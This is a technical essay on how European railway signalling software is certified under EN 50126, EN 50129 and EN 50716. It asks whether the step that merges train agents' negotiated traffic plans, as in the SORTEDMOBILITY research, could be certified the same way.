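# Railway signalling safety standards as a model for certifying plan merging among learned agents

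## How railway signalling is certified

Railway signalling is the equipment that keeps trains apart and keeps them off points (the movable rails at a junction) that are not yet in position. A train at speed can need more than a kilometre to stop, so drivers often see an obstacle too late, and the railway has to secure the path before the train enters it. Computers do most of this work on new installations. In Europe, a family of standards governs how suppliers build those computers, what evidence they must give the railway that buys them, and which people outside the project must examine that evidence.

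These standards were written for ordinary software, in which programmers write every rule. A traffic controller could instead consist of many agents that learned their behaviour in simulation. Each agent proposes a plan for itself and the trains near it. The agents agree on which proposals to keep, and a final merge step combines them into a single plan of routes and passing orders. Whether a railway could certify that merge step as it certifies a signalling computer depends on how the existing process works, especially on what its failure rates measure.

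### Three layers of train control

A modern main line has three layers of control. The first is the traffic management system, which plans train routes, order and times, and revises them when something goes wrong. If a freight train loses ten minutes, for example, the system, or the dispatcher who uses it, may let an express go first. The number of trains can be large. SNCF, the French national railway, runs about 15,000 a day, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, car and railway companies.

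The traffic management system carries out a plan by sending requests to the interlocking, the signalling system that lets a train proceed only when its route is clear, locked and protected from other trains. Suppose the request is for a route from a station's entry signal to platform 2. The interlocking refuses if any track section (the smallest stretch of track on which the signalling can detect a train) on the route is occupied, or if another route already holds some of the same track. Otherwise it moves the points, waits for detectors to confirm their position, and locks them. It checks that points on adjoining tracks would turn away a train that overran a signal there. Then it shows a proceed signal and holds the lock until the train has passed. The rules are few and fixed enough that engineers have mathematically proved some interlockings correct.

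On-board protection enforces the permission a train has received. A computer compares the train's speed and position with that permission and applies the brakes if the driver does not. On lines with radio-based control, a trackside computer turns the interlocking's information into a "movement authority", a permission to run as far as a stated point.

The effect of an error depends heavily on where it enters the system. If the traffic management system requests a route that conflicts with another train, the interlocking rejects the request and the train is delayed. If the interlocking wrongly treats an occupied section as clear, the train receives a false permission to proceed and the on-board computer enforces it. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch edition of the European standard EN 50129, gives the interlocking and the on-board computer as an example of two functions that are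 not independent, because one supplies the other's input. Planning errors are therefore safe only if the interlocking's rules cover them. The interlocking may correctly grant every route in a plan that sends an electric train onto a line without overhead wires, or that leaves four trains each waiting for another to move.

### The three standards and their current editions

EN 50126 covers the railway system as a whole. The standard, which has two parts, both from 2017, sets out a life cycle from concept through system definition, risk analysis, requirements, architecture, design, manufacture, validation, acceptance and operation to disposal. It also sets out how to identify hazards and assess risk. A hazard here is a condition that could lead to an accident, such as a proceed signal into an occupied section.

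EN 50129 applies that process to electronic signalling systems. It defines the evidence that a supplier must present and the safety case, the document that must contain it. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, published a successor to the 2018 edition, *Railway Application* (2026), in May 2026. National bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, so the two editions will overlap for some time. The main changes that CENELEC lists concern qualification tests, tools, cybersecurity and the treatment of the lowest grade of software and equipment. The list includes no change to the 2018 edition's failure-rate bands or fail-safe principles.

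EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), covers software. It was published in November 2023 and replaced both EN 50128, the signalling software standard that most of the literature still cites, and EN 50657, its counterpart for software on trains. Its foreword gives 30 October 2026 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards, and that date has now passed. A catalogue entry lists EN 50128 as withdrawn and an amendment to EN 50716 as in development. The change has little effect on suppliers of existing products, because software developed under any version of EN 50128 may still count as compliant, and the new standard applies in full to an existing system only if it undergoes major modifications.

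### Random and systematic failures

A random failure, such as a hardware fault, occurs at a rate engineers can estimate statistically. Nobody can predict when a particular relay or memory chip will fail, but a manufacturer with a hundred thousand of them in service can measure how many fail in a million hours. A systematic failure comes from an error in specification, design, data or software, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. For example, a programmer might overlook the case of a train long enough to stand on three track sections at once, so that the interlocking releases the route behind it too early. Every copy of the program will do this whenever a train is that long, and only then, even on new hardware.

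NEN traces systematic faults to human errors at any stage, from specification and design to installation, maintenance and modification. Hardware can have both random and systematic faults. CENELEC recognises only systematic faults in software, because a program does not wear out and any fault in it has been there since it was written.

The 2018 text of EN 50129 states that random failure integrity is the only part of safety integrity that anyone can quantify. The conditions that trigger a systematic fault do arise with some frequency, but a supplier can't measure that frequency without knowing the conditions, and a supplier who knew them would remove the fault.

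### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Certification is based on the tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous failure, stated per hour and per function. The railway duty holder, the body accountable for operating the railway, is responsible for setting it. EN 50129 specifies no THRs and leaves the criterion for acceptable risk to legislation. The duty holder can estimate the risk explicitly, compare the new system with existing ones, or argue qualitatively, but the result must be a list of hazards with a rate for each.

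Before that, the hazards have to be identified. NEN describes an empirical phase, based on checklists and past experience, and a deductive phase, based on brainstorming and structured what-if studies. According to a note in the standard, a list of hundreds of hazards usually indicates a badly conducted study. The standard also states that novel technology brings hazards and failure modes nobody has experience with, and that new hazards found during design must go through the same analysis as the rest.

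The THR then passes down to the system's functions. In EN 50129, the resulting target for each function is called its tolerable functional failure rate. When a single function causes the hazard, this rate equals the THR. Each band of rates corresponds to a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026), a paper by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, gives the bands directly as THRs. The last column of the table below converts the hourly rates into years of continuous operation.

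| SIL | Tolerable rate of dangerous failure, per hour and per function | About one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

An example with invented figures shows how a hazard acquires its SIL. A network has 400 similar interlockings, and the hazard is a proceed signal into an occupied section. The duty holder decides to tolerate one collision from this cause in 250 years across the whole network. That is one collision per interlocking in 400 × 250 = 100,000 years, or 8.76 × 10⁸ hours, which gives a tolerable collision rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Not every false signal ends in a collision, since the driver may see the other train in time or the other train may move off. If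 the analysis supports a figure of one collision for every four false signals, the hazard itself may occur four times as often:

THR = 4 × 1.14 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

This is one false signal per interlocking every 25,000 years, which falls in the band for SIL 4. The result matches practice on the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking has SIL 4 and the vehicle door control has SIL 3, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues.

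Functions with a target above 10⁻⁵ per hour get no SIL. They fall under basic integrity, which still requires a controlled development process for software. No SIL band covers targets below 10⁻⁹ per hour either, so the supplier must divide the function into independent parts, or meet SIL 4 and add other technical or operational measures.

If the failure of either of two functions can cause the hazard, their failure rates add up, so each gets only a share of the target rate and must meet a stricter requirement. If the hazard occurs only when both fail, the supplier may assign lower SILs to each, on strict conditions. The functions must use different approaches or technology, neither may rely on the other's output, and no common cause, random or systematic, may make both fail. The barriers and warning lights at a level crossing can meet these conditions, but according to NEN, a control function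 and the protection function that monitors it do not, because they cooperate on one task. The supplier of a planner paired with a device that checks its plans therefore could not simply treat the two as independent and assign lower SILs to both.

### Why software gets its level from methods

Nobody has confirmed by measurement that SIL 4 software fails less than once in 10⁸ hours. When a system runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, the usual statistical rule puts its failure rate below about 3/*T* with 95% confidence. To show by testing that the interlocking in the example meets its THR of 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a supplier would therefore have to run it for about 650 million hours, or 75,000 years, without a dangerous failure. Four hundred interlockings running the same program would need almost two centuries, with no dangerous failure and no change to the software.

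EN 50129 allows field experience as evidence if, among other conditions, it covers at least ten systems in different applications, 10⁵ operating hours and a year of service. By the rule above, 10⁵ hours without failure support a claimed failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The standard therefore treats such statistics as optional support for other evidence.

The standards prescribe methods according to safety integrity level (SIL). Software has the same SIL as the function it carries out, and tables in EN 50716 rank techniques for each level as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. The tables cover requirements, architecture, coding, code analysis and testing, among other things. EN 50129 has similar tables for the system around the software. For example, it highly recommends a formal or semi-formal specification at SIL 3 and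 SIL 4 but makes no recommendation at lower levels. A supplier who omits a highly recommended technique must record the reason, unless the supplier uses another combination of techniques that the standard approves. A supplier may also use a technique that is not in the tables if they can justify its effectiveness.

The levels are only loosely connected to failure rates. The CENELEC tables require the same techniques for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the same for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the tolerable rates in each pair differ by a factor of ten. EN 50129 also lets a supplier that has followed the methods for a given SIL leave systematic failures out of the calculation used to show that the target rate is met. The 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ in the example is therefore a calculated rate for hardware only. The software is accepted as good enough to match it because of a professional consensus that the required methods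 produce such software.

NEN notes that a system must both meet the numerical target and follow the methods to achieve the SIL. CENELEC concedes that nobody yet knows how to show that a safety program of any real complexity is free of faults. The case for the methods rests on decades of use with programs that people wrote and other people could read. That record is a reasonable basis for trusting similar programs, but a much weaker one for trusting programs of a different kind.

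### What a safety case contains

A safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. NEN prescribes six parts:

1. The definition of the system, with version numbers for all requirements, designs and application documents.
2. The quality management report, with evidence that the supplier controlled the work well enough to keep human error down.
3. The safety management report, which covers the safety plan, the hazard log, the reviews and the checks made in each phase of the life cycle.
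4. The technical safety report, which explains why the design itself is safe.
5. References to the safety cases of other systems on which this one depends.
6. The conclusion, which argues that the system is adequately safe under stated conditions.

The technical safety report contains most of the engineering. It must show that the system works correctly without faults and stays safe when faults occur. It must also cover external influences such as temperature, vibration, electrical interference and unauthorised access. The argument holds only within the limits that the specification sets for those influences. The standard gives no assurance outside those limits, although designers should still keep the system safe there where they reasonably can.

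The report also lists the application conditions, which are the assumptions the supplier passes to whoever installs, operates or maintains the system. If a component is safe only when a technician tests it every six months, that test is an application condition, and the safety case at the next level up must either show that the condition is met or pass it on again. Each condition has to link to at least one hazard. A system with many application conditions depends heavily on its surroundings and is expensive to integrate.

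An electronic interlocking usually has a generic safety case, which suppliers can reuse across stations, and a specific one for each track layout. The generic case covers the hardware, the common software and the signalling principles the interlocking follows, while the specific case covers the data describing the layout. Another country's railway can accept the generic case without a new assessment, a practice known as cross-acceptance. It can never accept a specific case this way, because a sound program may still receive wrong data about a particular set of points.

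The safety case stays open after trains start to run, and every later change request needs an assessment of its effect on safety. If a change could affect safety, the supplier repeats the relevant part of the life cycle under the same controls as for a new design and updates the documents. This work is manageable for an interlocking that changes every few years, but it would be a very heavy burden for software retrained every month.

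### Three ways to fail safely

After any single random hardware fault that engineers recognise as possible, a SIL 3 or SIL 4 system must enter or stay in a safe state, which is a condition it can always fall back to without danger. Railways have the advantage of such a state, since all trains can be stopped. EN 50129 recognises three ways to reach the safe state.

Under inherent fail-safety, a single item performs the safety function, and every credible way it can fail is harmless. In the classic signalling relay, for example, current holds the contacts closed, and if the current stops, gravity opens them and the signal goes to stop. The supplier must show that every failure mode of every component is harmless, which is feasible for a relay but not for a processor.

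Reactive fail-safety also uses one item to perform the function, but a separate detection mechanism monitors that item and quickly forces the safe state when it finds a dangerous fault. The detection mechanism counts as a second item and must be independent of the first. Detection and response together must be fast enough that a brief wrong output cannot do harm.

In composite fail-safety at least two items perform the same function, and the system does anything permissive, such as clearing a signal, only if enough of them agree. NEN gives an approximate formula for two identical items. If each fails at a rate *FR* per hour, and *SDT* is the time needed to detect a first fault and force a safe state, then the rate at which both are wrong together is

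FFR ≈ 2 × FR² × SDT.

If two computers each fail once in 10,000 hours (FR = 10⁻⁴) and the system catches a first fault within one hour, the pair fails dangerously at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, five thousand times less often than one computer alone. If nobody notices the first fault for 1,000 hours, the advantage shrinks to a factor of about ten, and the approximation starts to become inaccurate. To meet the 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ from the earlier example, this pair would have to detect and neutralise a first fault within about 14 minutes.

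Many interlockings use two-out-of-three voting, in which three computers run the same logic on the same inputs and two must agree. If one disagrees, the system shuts it out, and the remaining two must then agree or the signals go to stop. The third computer is there mainly to keep trains running. Two computers that must agree already provide the safety, but with only two, a single hardware fault would halt the station. EN 50129 mentions two-out-of-three as a measure for availability.

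Voting of this kind protects only against random faults. Three copies of the same program contain the same mistakes and can all produce the same wrong output, so using identical copies does not let the supplier claim a lower SIL for the software in each. Different programs, ideally from different teams, give some protection against such mistakes if the supplier can show that they fail differently. Voting on exact agreement also assumes that healthy computers produce the same output from the same input. If they might not, a disagreement does not show that one of them is faulty.

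A related rule covers equipment that was not developed under the railway process, such as an industrial computer or an operating system, and whose inner workings nobody can fully model. NEN allows such an item to perform part of a safety function. For each dangerous way the item could fail, the supplier must show that the failure cannot credibly occur, provide a full safety demonstration for the item, or have something outside the item detect the failure and force a safe state in time. The third option is the obvious one for a component that is hard to analyse, because the supplier then has to prove that the outside mechanism works.

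### Who checks whom

The standards give two reasons for separating the roles on a project. People who work on the same task tend to share misconceptions, and people who judge safety should not feel pressure from colleagues, superiors or the sales department. A designer turns requirements into a solution. A verifier checks that the output of each phase meets its requirements, and a validator judges whether the finished product meets its safety requirements and suits its intended use.

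At every level, including basic integrity, designers must not verify or validate their own systems. One person may be both verifier and validator, but another competent person must then review the work. From SIL 1 upwards, the people who specified, designed or programmed a software component must not test it. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the validator must not report to the project manager, who is responsible for the schedule. In software projects, the validator must also formally agree or disagree with each release.

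The independent safety assessor is a person or body outside the project that judges whether the safety case is sound. The assessor may not belong to the project team or report to its manager, but may work for the supplier, the railway or a third party. Under EN 50129, the assessor decides whether the project complied with the standard and carried out the safety process adequately, and whether the system is safe enough for its purpose. The assessor must do more than read documents, and is free to interview staff, witness tests, inspect equipment and run analyses. The assessor may also attach conditions to the system's operation.

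The duty holder, not the assessor, is responsible for the THR and, subject to any further legal requirements, for deciding whether to accept the system. Nor can an assessor establish that software contains no faults, for the reason CENELEC concedes. A favourable report is therefore a judgement about evidence and process by someone with no stake in the schedule, and its value depends on whether the assessor understands the technology well enough to recognise good evidence.

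The assessor also examines less at lower integrity levels. For basic integrity, NEN has the assessor examine only the steps that led to that classification. If the analysis shows that a function does not affect safety, EN 50129 no longer applies to it. A traffic management system whose requests the interlocking can always refuse may well be classified as basic integrity or as not affecting safety. In that case, nobody outside the project examines how the planner works, and the safety argument depends entirely on the claim that the interlocking covers every hazard a bad plan could create.

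European Regulation 402/2013 adds a common safety method for judging the risk of technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway. Delseny and colleagues describe its three principles for accepting a risk: compliance with a recognised code of practice, comparison with a similar system already in use, or an explicit analysis of the risk. A conventional interlocking can rely largely on codes of practice and precedent. A merge step for the plans of learned agents would have neither, so it would need explicit analysis, the most demanding of the three.

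The regulation assigns the independent review to an assessment body, which examines whether the proposer of a change has applied the risk management process properly and whether the results support the conclusion. The proposer remains responsible for safety. The assessment body's work overlaps with that of the independent safety assessor, but the assessment body applies the regulation to a change in the railway, while the safety assessor applies EN 50129 to a signalling product. Delseny and colleagues note that approval ultimately rests on an independent expert's opinion, and that an expert who lacks confidence in the evidence can ask for more.

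### Learned agents and non-deterministic components

A learned agent is an agent whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from written rules. A non-deterministic component can give different outputs for the same specified input. These are separate properties, though they are often discussed together, and Delseny and colleagues call machine learning "fundamentally stochastic" in contrast to conventional software. Training usually involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different agents, but once training has stopped, many agents always return the same output for the same input. A group of agents with no learning in them can also be non-deterministic if the outcome of their negotiation depends on which message arrives first.

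Training leaves no written rule for a verifier to compare with a requirement, which undermines the methods used in place of a measured failure rate. Non-determinism conflicts with more basic assumptions of the certification process. EN 50129 defines a function as an action with "a defined output in response to a defined input", and EN 50716 requires software tests to be repeatable. A component that passes a test and later fails the same test, with nothing broken, fits neither the statistics for hardware nor the usual model of a software fault, which recurs whenever its known conditions recur.

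Railways have so far kept learned components out of safety functions. Delseny and colleagues reported in 2021 that signalling and speed control did not rely on machine learning, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues found in September 2026 that the industry still used artificial intelligence only where safety did not depend on it.

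## Trains that agree on their own traffic plan on a simulated Italian line

SORTEDMOBILITY, a European research project that began in May 2021, developed a traffic management system in which trains propose plans, negotiate over them and send the results to a control centre for merging. According to *Self-Organized Rail Traffic for the Evolution of Decentralized MOBILITY*, the project page of the French research funder ANR, the partners included SNCF and the Italian and Danish infrastructure managers, and the aim was a proof of concept in simulation. *Self-organization for train re-scheduling and re-routing* (D'Amato, Naldini and colleagues, 2023) tests an early version on part of the line from Paris to Le Havre. *Self-organizing railway traffic management* (Naldini, Oddi and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete version and tests it on a busy line in Lombardy. Its agents run an optimisation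 program and do not use machine learning, so the merge step can be studied without the complications of learning.

There are two main reasons to let trains negotiate. First, central optimisation becomes slow on large networks. Second, competing companies share tracks in Europe's open rail market and may not want to disclose what a minute of delay costs them, since the figure could reveal their passenger numbers. A train that negotiates for itself can use its true costs and keep them private.

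### How a train forms its hypotheses

Every five minutes, software acting for each train receives the current traffic plan and the positions of all trains. The first step, neighbourhood selection, identifies the track sections the train could occupy within a time horizon (15 minutes in the main experiment) by any route still open to it. Any other train that could occupy one of those sections within the same period becomes a neighbour.

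The train then generates hypotheses with a variant of RECIFE-MILP, an established optimiser for rescheduling trains. The optimiser describes the traffic with linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 if a train takes a certain route and 0 if it does not. It first improves the times with all routes fixed, then searches other routes, starting from that result. It may change the routes and times of the train and its neighbours, but every other train must keep its route and leave the area no later than expected.

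For train *i*, the optimiser minimises

cost = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × dⱼ,

where *dⱼ* is the delay of train *j* when it leaves the area and *wᵢⱼ* is the cost that train *i* assigns to each unit of that delay. A train knows its own weight and guesses the others. A selfish train could set all the other weights to zero. In the experiment, every train gave some weight to all the others, and the true weights ranged from 15–24 for freight trains to 24–40 for high-speed trains.

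Each hypothesis is a complete traffic plan with a path for every train, meaning the sequence of track sections it will use and when it will use them. In the experiment, a train generated at most two hypotheses: the best new plan the optimiser found within three minutes, and the current plan. Neighbouring trains also exchange hypotheses, which gives each train more options with almost no extra computation.

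The third module checks whether a hypothesis of train A is compatible with one of train B. It takes A's path from A's hypothesis and B's path from B's hypothesis. If the two paths overlap in time on any track section, the hypotheses are incompatible. The check ignores the paths of all other trains, so two hypotheses can be compatible even if one assumes that a third train will wait and the other assumes that it will go first.

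### How the trains reach consensus

Each train begins by selecting its cheapest hypothesis. The trains then reconsider one at a time. The train whose turn it is picks up to *K* of its neighbours at random and looks up which hypotheses they have currently selected. For each of its own hypotheses *h*, it counts χ(*h*), the number of those *K* selections that are compatible with *h*. It then applies a simple rule:

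- If χ = *K* for its current hypothesis, it keeps that hypothesis.
- If χ < *K*, it switches to the hypothesis with the highest χ. If several tie, it takes the cheapest.

The process ends when every train's selection is compatible with all its neighbours' selections, or when it reaches a turn limit, which was 100,000 in the experiment. The rule is inspired by voter models, in which members of a population copy the opinions of randomly chosen neighbours until they all agree, although the trains' selections only need to be compatible, not identical.

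Suppose a train has four neighbours and two hypotheses. The current one is compatible with two of the neighbours' selections and the other with three. If *K* = 4, the train consults all four neighbours and switches. If *K* = 1, it consults only one, and half the time that neighbour's selection is compatible with the current hypothesis, so the train has no reason to change. A high *K* brings agreement sooner, but a train that must suit many neighbours at once may have to accept a worse hypothesis. With a low *K*, agreement takes longer, but the trains have more chance of settling on better hypotheses.

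Fixing *K* at any value above 1 can also make agents oscillate endlessly between incompatible selections, as D'Amato, Pellegrini and Trianni (2025) found in *Decentralised multi-agent coordination for real-time railway traffic management*. Setting *K* to 1 prevents this, because a single incompatible neighbour is then enough to make an agent move, but large groups sometimes ran out of turns before they agreed. D'Amato and colleagues therefore started with all neighbours and gradually reduced *K* to 1. Naldini and colleagues use the same strategy.

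### What the merge step does

Each train sends its selected hypothesis to the control centre, which uses these to update the current plan. The centre handles each connected group of trains separately, where a group consists of trains that are neighbours directly or through a chain of other neighbours. If a group reached consensus, the centre replaces each member's path with the one from that member's own selected hypothesis. Otherwise, all the group's members keep their paths from the current plan.

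The centre then checks every track section for overlapping paths. Overlaps are possible even after full consensus, because each train planned around the old paths of trains outside its neighbourhood. If only one of two non-neighbouring trains changes its path, the new path still fits the other's old one, but if both change, their new paths may overlap.

When the check finds an overlap, the centre repairs the plan with another variant of RECIFE-MILP. The repair keeps all routes and every scheduling decision that takes effect within the 15-minute horizon, since the trains have agreed on those. It can change times and passing orders only beyond that horizon. The centre minimises total delay with equal weights for all trains, because the companies have not told it their costs.

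An example with four trains shows how an overlap arises. Naldini and colleagues illustrate their process with trains A, B, C and D, where A, B and C are all neighbours of one another and D's only neighbour is C. The times and track layout that follow are invented. It is 10:00, so the horizon ends at 10:15, and A and D will both use track section X at about 10:30. Train C is running late, which affects both of them:

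- D was due to follow C through a junction at 10:08. It now goes first and gains two minutes.
- A was due to follow C through another junction at 10:12. It still does, and loses two minutes.

When A generated its hypothesis, it assumed D would enter X at 10:32, as in the current plan. D assumed A would have cleared X by 10:30. Each new path fits the other train's old path, and all four trains reach consensus. The overlap appears only when the control centre combines the new paths.

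| Train | Time in X, current plan | Time in X, selected hypothesis | Time in X, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:28–10:30 | 10:30–10:32 | 10:32–10:34 |
| D | 10:32–10:34 | 10:30–10:32 | 10:30–10:32 |

C's neighbourhood includes both A and D, so C's hypothesis contains a plan in which A and D do not meet at X. But the merge takes only C's path from that hypothesis, so it does not keep A and D apart. A and D may have received C's hypothesis during sharing, but they had no reason to switch to it, since their own hypotheses scored better and were compatible with those of all their neighbours.

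The repair keeps the order at the two junctions, and the centre has to decide which train goes first through X. If A waits, it loses two minutes. If D waits, it loses two minutes and so does B, which follows D further along the line. The centre therefore makes A wait, which minimises the total delay. But the companies weight each minute by type of train. If A is a high-speed train with a weight of 40 per minute and B and D are freight trains with a weight of 15, the weighted delay is 2 × 40 = 80, whereas the other order would have given 4 × 15 = 60. The trains reconsider the repaired plan five minutes later and may correct the mistake.

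Naldini and colleagues acknowledge that a central merge departs from strict self-organisation, in which every decision uses only local information. They keep it because only a check of the whole plan can guarantee that all the paths fit together, which they consider necessary for any real deployment. A single train could run the check, but they prefer the control centre because it is fairer to competing companies and closer to how railways work today. They do not describe what the centre should do if no repair exists within its limits, or if the solver fails to find one in time.

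### The experiment on the Segrate–Ospitaletto line

The test line runs 60 km from Segrate, near Milan, to Ospitaletto. About 150 trains use it each day, including freight, regional, intercity and high-speed services. Naldini and colleagues found that the real timetable left no significant room for optimisation, so they compressed it until a full day's traffic fitted into seven hours. The gains they report are therefore for a much busier line than the real one.

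Each of the 35 scenarios had 93 trains, which entered the line with random delays drawn from historical patterns. For example, 24% of passenger trains from Segrate entered on time and another 47% were up to five minutes late. OpenTrack, a detailed railway simulator, then ran the traffic. Every five minutes it output the state of the line, received a new plan and continued. This closed loop let later decisions correct earlier ones, as they would on a real railway.

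The comparison included four other methods. The first was first come, first served, in which the train that can pass first does so. The second was a central version of RECIFE-MILP, which planned for all trains at once and had three minutes for each decision. The third had the same three minutes but spent the first 30 seconds choosing up to six promising routes for each train. The fourth gave the central optimiser an hour for each decision, far too long for real use, to get as close as possible to the best plan.

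| Compared with | Average reduction in delay, weighted by cost | Average reduction in delay, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 31% | 28% |
| Central optimiser, three minutes | 5% | 4% |
| Central optimiser with preselected routes | 3% | 2% |

The self-organising trains did better than the first two methods in all 35 scenarios. The central optimiser with preselected routes beat them in two, by at most 0.3%. The one-hour optimiser had a small but statistically significant advantage over the trains on unweighted delay and none on weighted delay, and the trains beat it on both measures in 11 scenarios.

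Trains with partial information can outperform an optimiser with information on the whole line because, according to Naldini and colleagues, their planning problems are smaller. The central optimiser had to plan for up to 40 trains, and after three minutes its solution could still be almost 20% from the optimum on average. Each train planned for only about ten neighbours and nearly always found the optimum for its own problem. Naldini and colleagues also considered whether the trains benefited from using costs that the central optimiser did not have. That seems unlikely, since the train with the higher cost went first in 46% of potential conflicts under both methods.

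The trains reached consensus in all 1,974 calls of the selection module. In 1,614 of them (81.8%), their first choices were already compatible. The trains chose the best compatible combination of hypotheses in 1,783 calls (90.3%), and in the rest their choice was at most 0.6% worse. In the 360 calls that needed negotiation, they found the best combination 47% of the time. These comparisons cover only the hypotheses the trains had generated, so a better traffic plan may have existed that no train proposed.

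Perfect agreement is not very surprising here, because each train keeps the current plan among its hypotheses, and the trains can always fall back on it together as long as it remains workable. Because every group agreed, the rule for groups that fail to agree was never used, and the results give no evidence of how well it works. The 1,974 successes also do not establish that failure is very rare. If the calls are treated as independent, the statistical rule used earlier for failure rates puts the chance of failure below about 0.15% per call with 95% confidence. At twelve calls an hour, that limit would still allow one failure every two or three days.

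The merged plan needed repair in 3.5% of cases, few enough to support the claim that most coordination takes place between the trains. But with a merge every five minutes, this line alone would need about ten repairs a day, so the repair procedure would be used routinely.

In *Effects of Social Interactions in Self-Organising Railway Traffic Management*, Oddi, Naldini and colleagues (2026) tested horizons from 5 to 30 minutes on the same line. Conflicts at the merge became more frequent as the horizon grew, even though a longer horizon should leave fewer trains outside one another's neighbourhoods. The solver had to intervene in at most 4% of tests, and conflicts occurred in at most 8% when overlaps that a simple shift in times could fix were included. Longer horizons did not reduce delay either.

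Oddi and colleagues' explanation is that longer horizons lead trains to change more of the plan, while some trains take no part in the negotiation and keep their old paths. Most of the conflicts involved a train still waiting to enter the area. Others arose between trains in separate groups, which had planned without knowledge of each other, and some between members of the same group, like A and D in the example. Naldini and colleagues had found no significant link between the number of separate groups and the need for repairs, so dividing the traffic into groups is probably not the main cause.

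Speed was not a problem in the simulation. The table gives the time each module took per decision.

| Module | Average, seconds | Maximum, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood selection | 12 | 23 |
| Hypothesis generation | 28 | 180 |
| Compatibility check | 1 | 5 |
| Consensus | 2 | 2 |
| Merge | 6 | 32 |

Even if every module took its maximum time in the same round, the total would be 242 seconds, 58 seconds less than the five minutes available. On a real railway, the trains would also need time to exchange messages by radio.

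### What is learned, and what can vary

No part of this controller is trained. Naldini and colleagues stress that it is fully explainable, because anyone can trace a decision back to the costs, constraints and selections that produced it. They criticise learned dispatchers as opaque and unable to guarantee feasible plans, but suggest that machine learning could in future improve how the process divides the traffic into smaller problems. The project did use machine learning elsewhere, to predict passenger demand.

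Either kind of learning could affect the merge. If a learned neighbourhood selection overlooked a train, a conflict that the trains would have settled themselves would go to the control centre. Replacing the optimiser with learned agents would be a bigger change, because the optimiser only produces plans that satisfy its constraints, whereas a learned agent might propose a path that conflicts with other trains or that no train could follow. The 3.5% repair rate might not hold for such a system, and a check for overlaps alone would miss paths that are impossible for other reasons.

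Although it involves no learning, the controller is a non-deterministic component. Its output can vary for three reasons:

- **Choice of neighbours.** Once *K* is smaller than the number of neighbours, a train consults a random selection of them, and different selections can lead it to different hypotheses.
- **Order of decisions.** The simulation picks at random which train decides next. On a real railway, the order would depend on the timing of computers and radio messages.
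- **Solver time limits.** If the optimiser has not finished after three minutes, the train uses the best plan found so far. A faster or less busy computer might have found a different one.

The first two made no difference in the 81.8% of calls where the trains agreed at once. In simulation, engineers can also remove them by fixing the sequence of random numbers. The time limit is harder to remove because it can change the hypotheses, and the maximum of 180 seconds for hypothesis generation indicates that some runs reached it. Such variation adds little delay, given the maximum loss of 0.6% in the consensus process, but two plans with almost the same delay can send trains in a different order. Repeated tests of the same scenario may therefore produce different merged plans.

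### Other self-organising methods

The 2025 study by D'Amato and colleagues treats the negotiation as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent chooses one train's path and knows only its neighbours' choices. Each path has a utility between 0 and 1, each pair of compatible neighbours adds 1, and the agents try to maximise the total. When several paths are equally compatible, an agent chooses between them at random, with better paths more likely, whereas in the version by Naldini and colleagues it always takes the best one. This random choice gives the 2025 version one more source of variation in its output.

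D'Amato and colleagues tested the rule on 1,200 artificial problems with 10 to 100 agents and up to eight paths each, running every problem 100 times. With a gradually falling *K*, the agents found a compatible combination in all but a few runs on the largest problems. They also did better than a classical algorithm in which agents always consult all their neighbours. On problems with few solutions, they found the best one about 80% of the time. When they settled for the second or third best, the typical loss was up to 10% in most cases and around 20% in the worst. The 0.6% loss on the Italian line is small by comparison, which suggests that the negotiations there were fairly easy. The same rule might do less well with agents that propose many conflicting plans.

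*A Self-organized Approach for Real-Time Railway Timetable Rescheduling* (Rigos, Quaglietta and Goverde, 2025) presents a similar algorithm, developed at Delft University of Technology, a partner in SORTEDMOBILITY. Its trains also build their own plans and negotiate with neighbours, and simulations showed that the method could limit the spread of delays. The same researchers reviewed the wider field in *Towards autonomous goal-oriented self-organisation in railways* (2026). Earlier designs include a market in which trains negotiate with track segments for routes, and junction agents that use genetic algorithms to decide the order of trains.

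The review classifies such systems by where their rules come from. In most, including the controller on the Italian line, designers fix the rules in advance. In others, an optimisation or learning process finds the rules before operation begins. The Delft researchers propose a third class, in which trains would suggest, vote on and revise their own rules while running, for example to give way to whichever train has the most costly passenger delay. They found no existing system of this kind. Such a system would be very hard to reconcile with a safety case that needs a new assessment after every relevant change. Under the proposal, human traffic controllers would still supervise the trains to keep their decisions within safety limits.

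*Trains of the Future*, an article from the project's funder, JPI Urban Europe, reports that SORTEDMOBILITY also simulated a rural line in Brittany and Copenhagen's suburban network. In the article, the project's coordinator, Paola Pellegrini, says she expects hybrid systems to come first, perhaps on rural lines within five to ten years. Experts surveyed by Quaglietta, Pellegrini and Trianni (2025) in *Potential analysis and recommendations for self-organising rail traffic management* identified legal barriers to data sharing, slow digitalisation, and the industry's reluctance to approve new rules as obstacles to deployment.

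### Why a feasible plan may not be safe

In this research, a plan is feasible if the trains can carry it out as written, which mainly requires that no two trains need the same track section at the same time. The plan and a model of the line are enough to check feasibility but not safety, which is a property of the railway in operation, including when equipment fails, data are wrong or people make mistakes.

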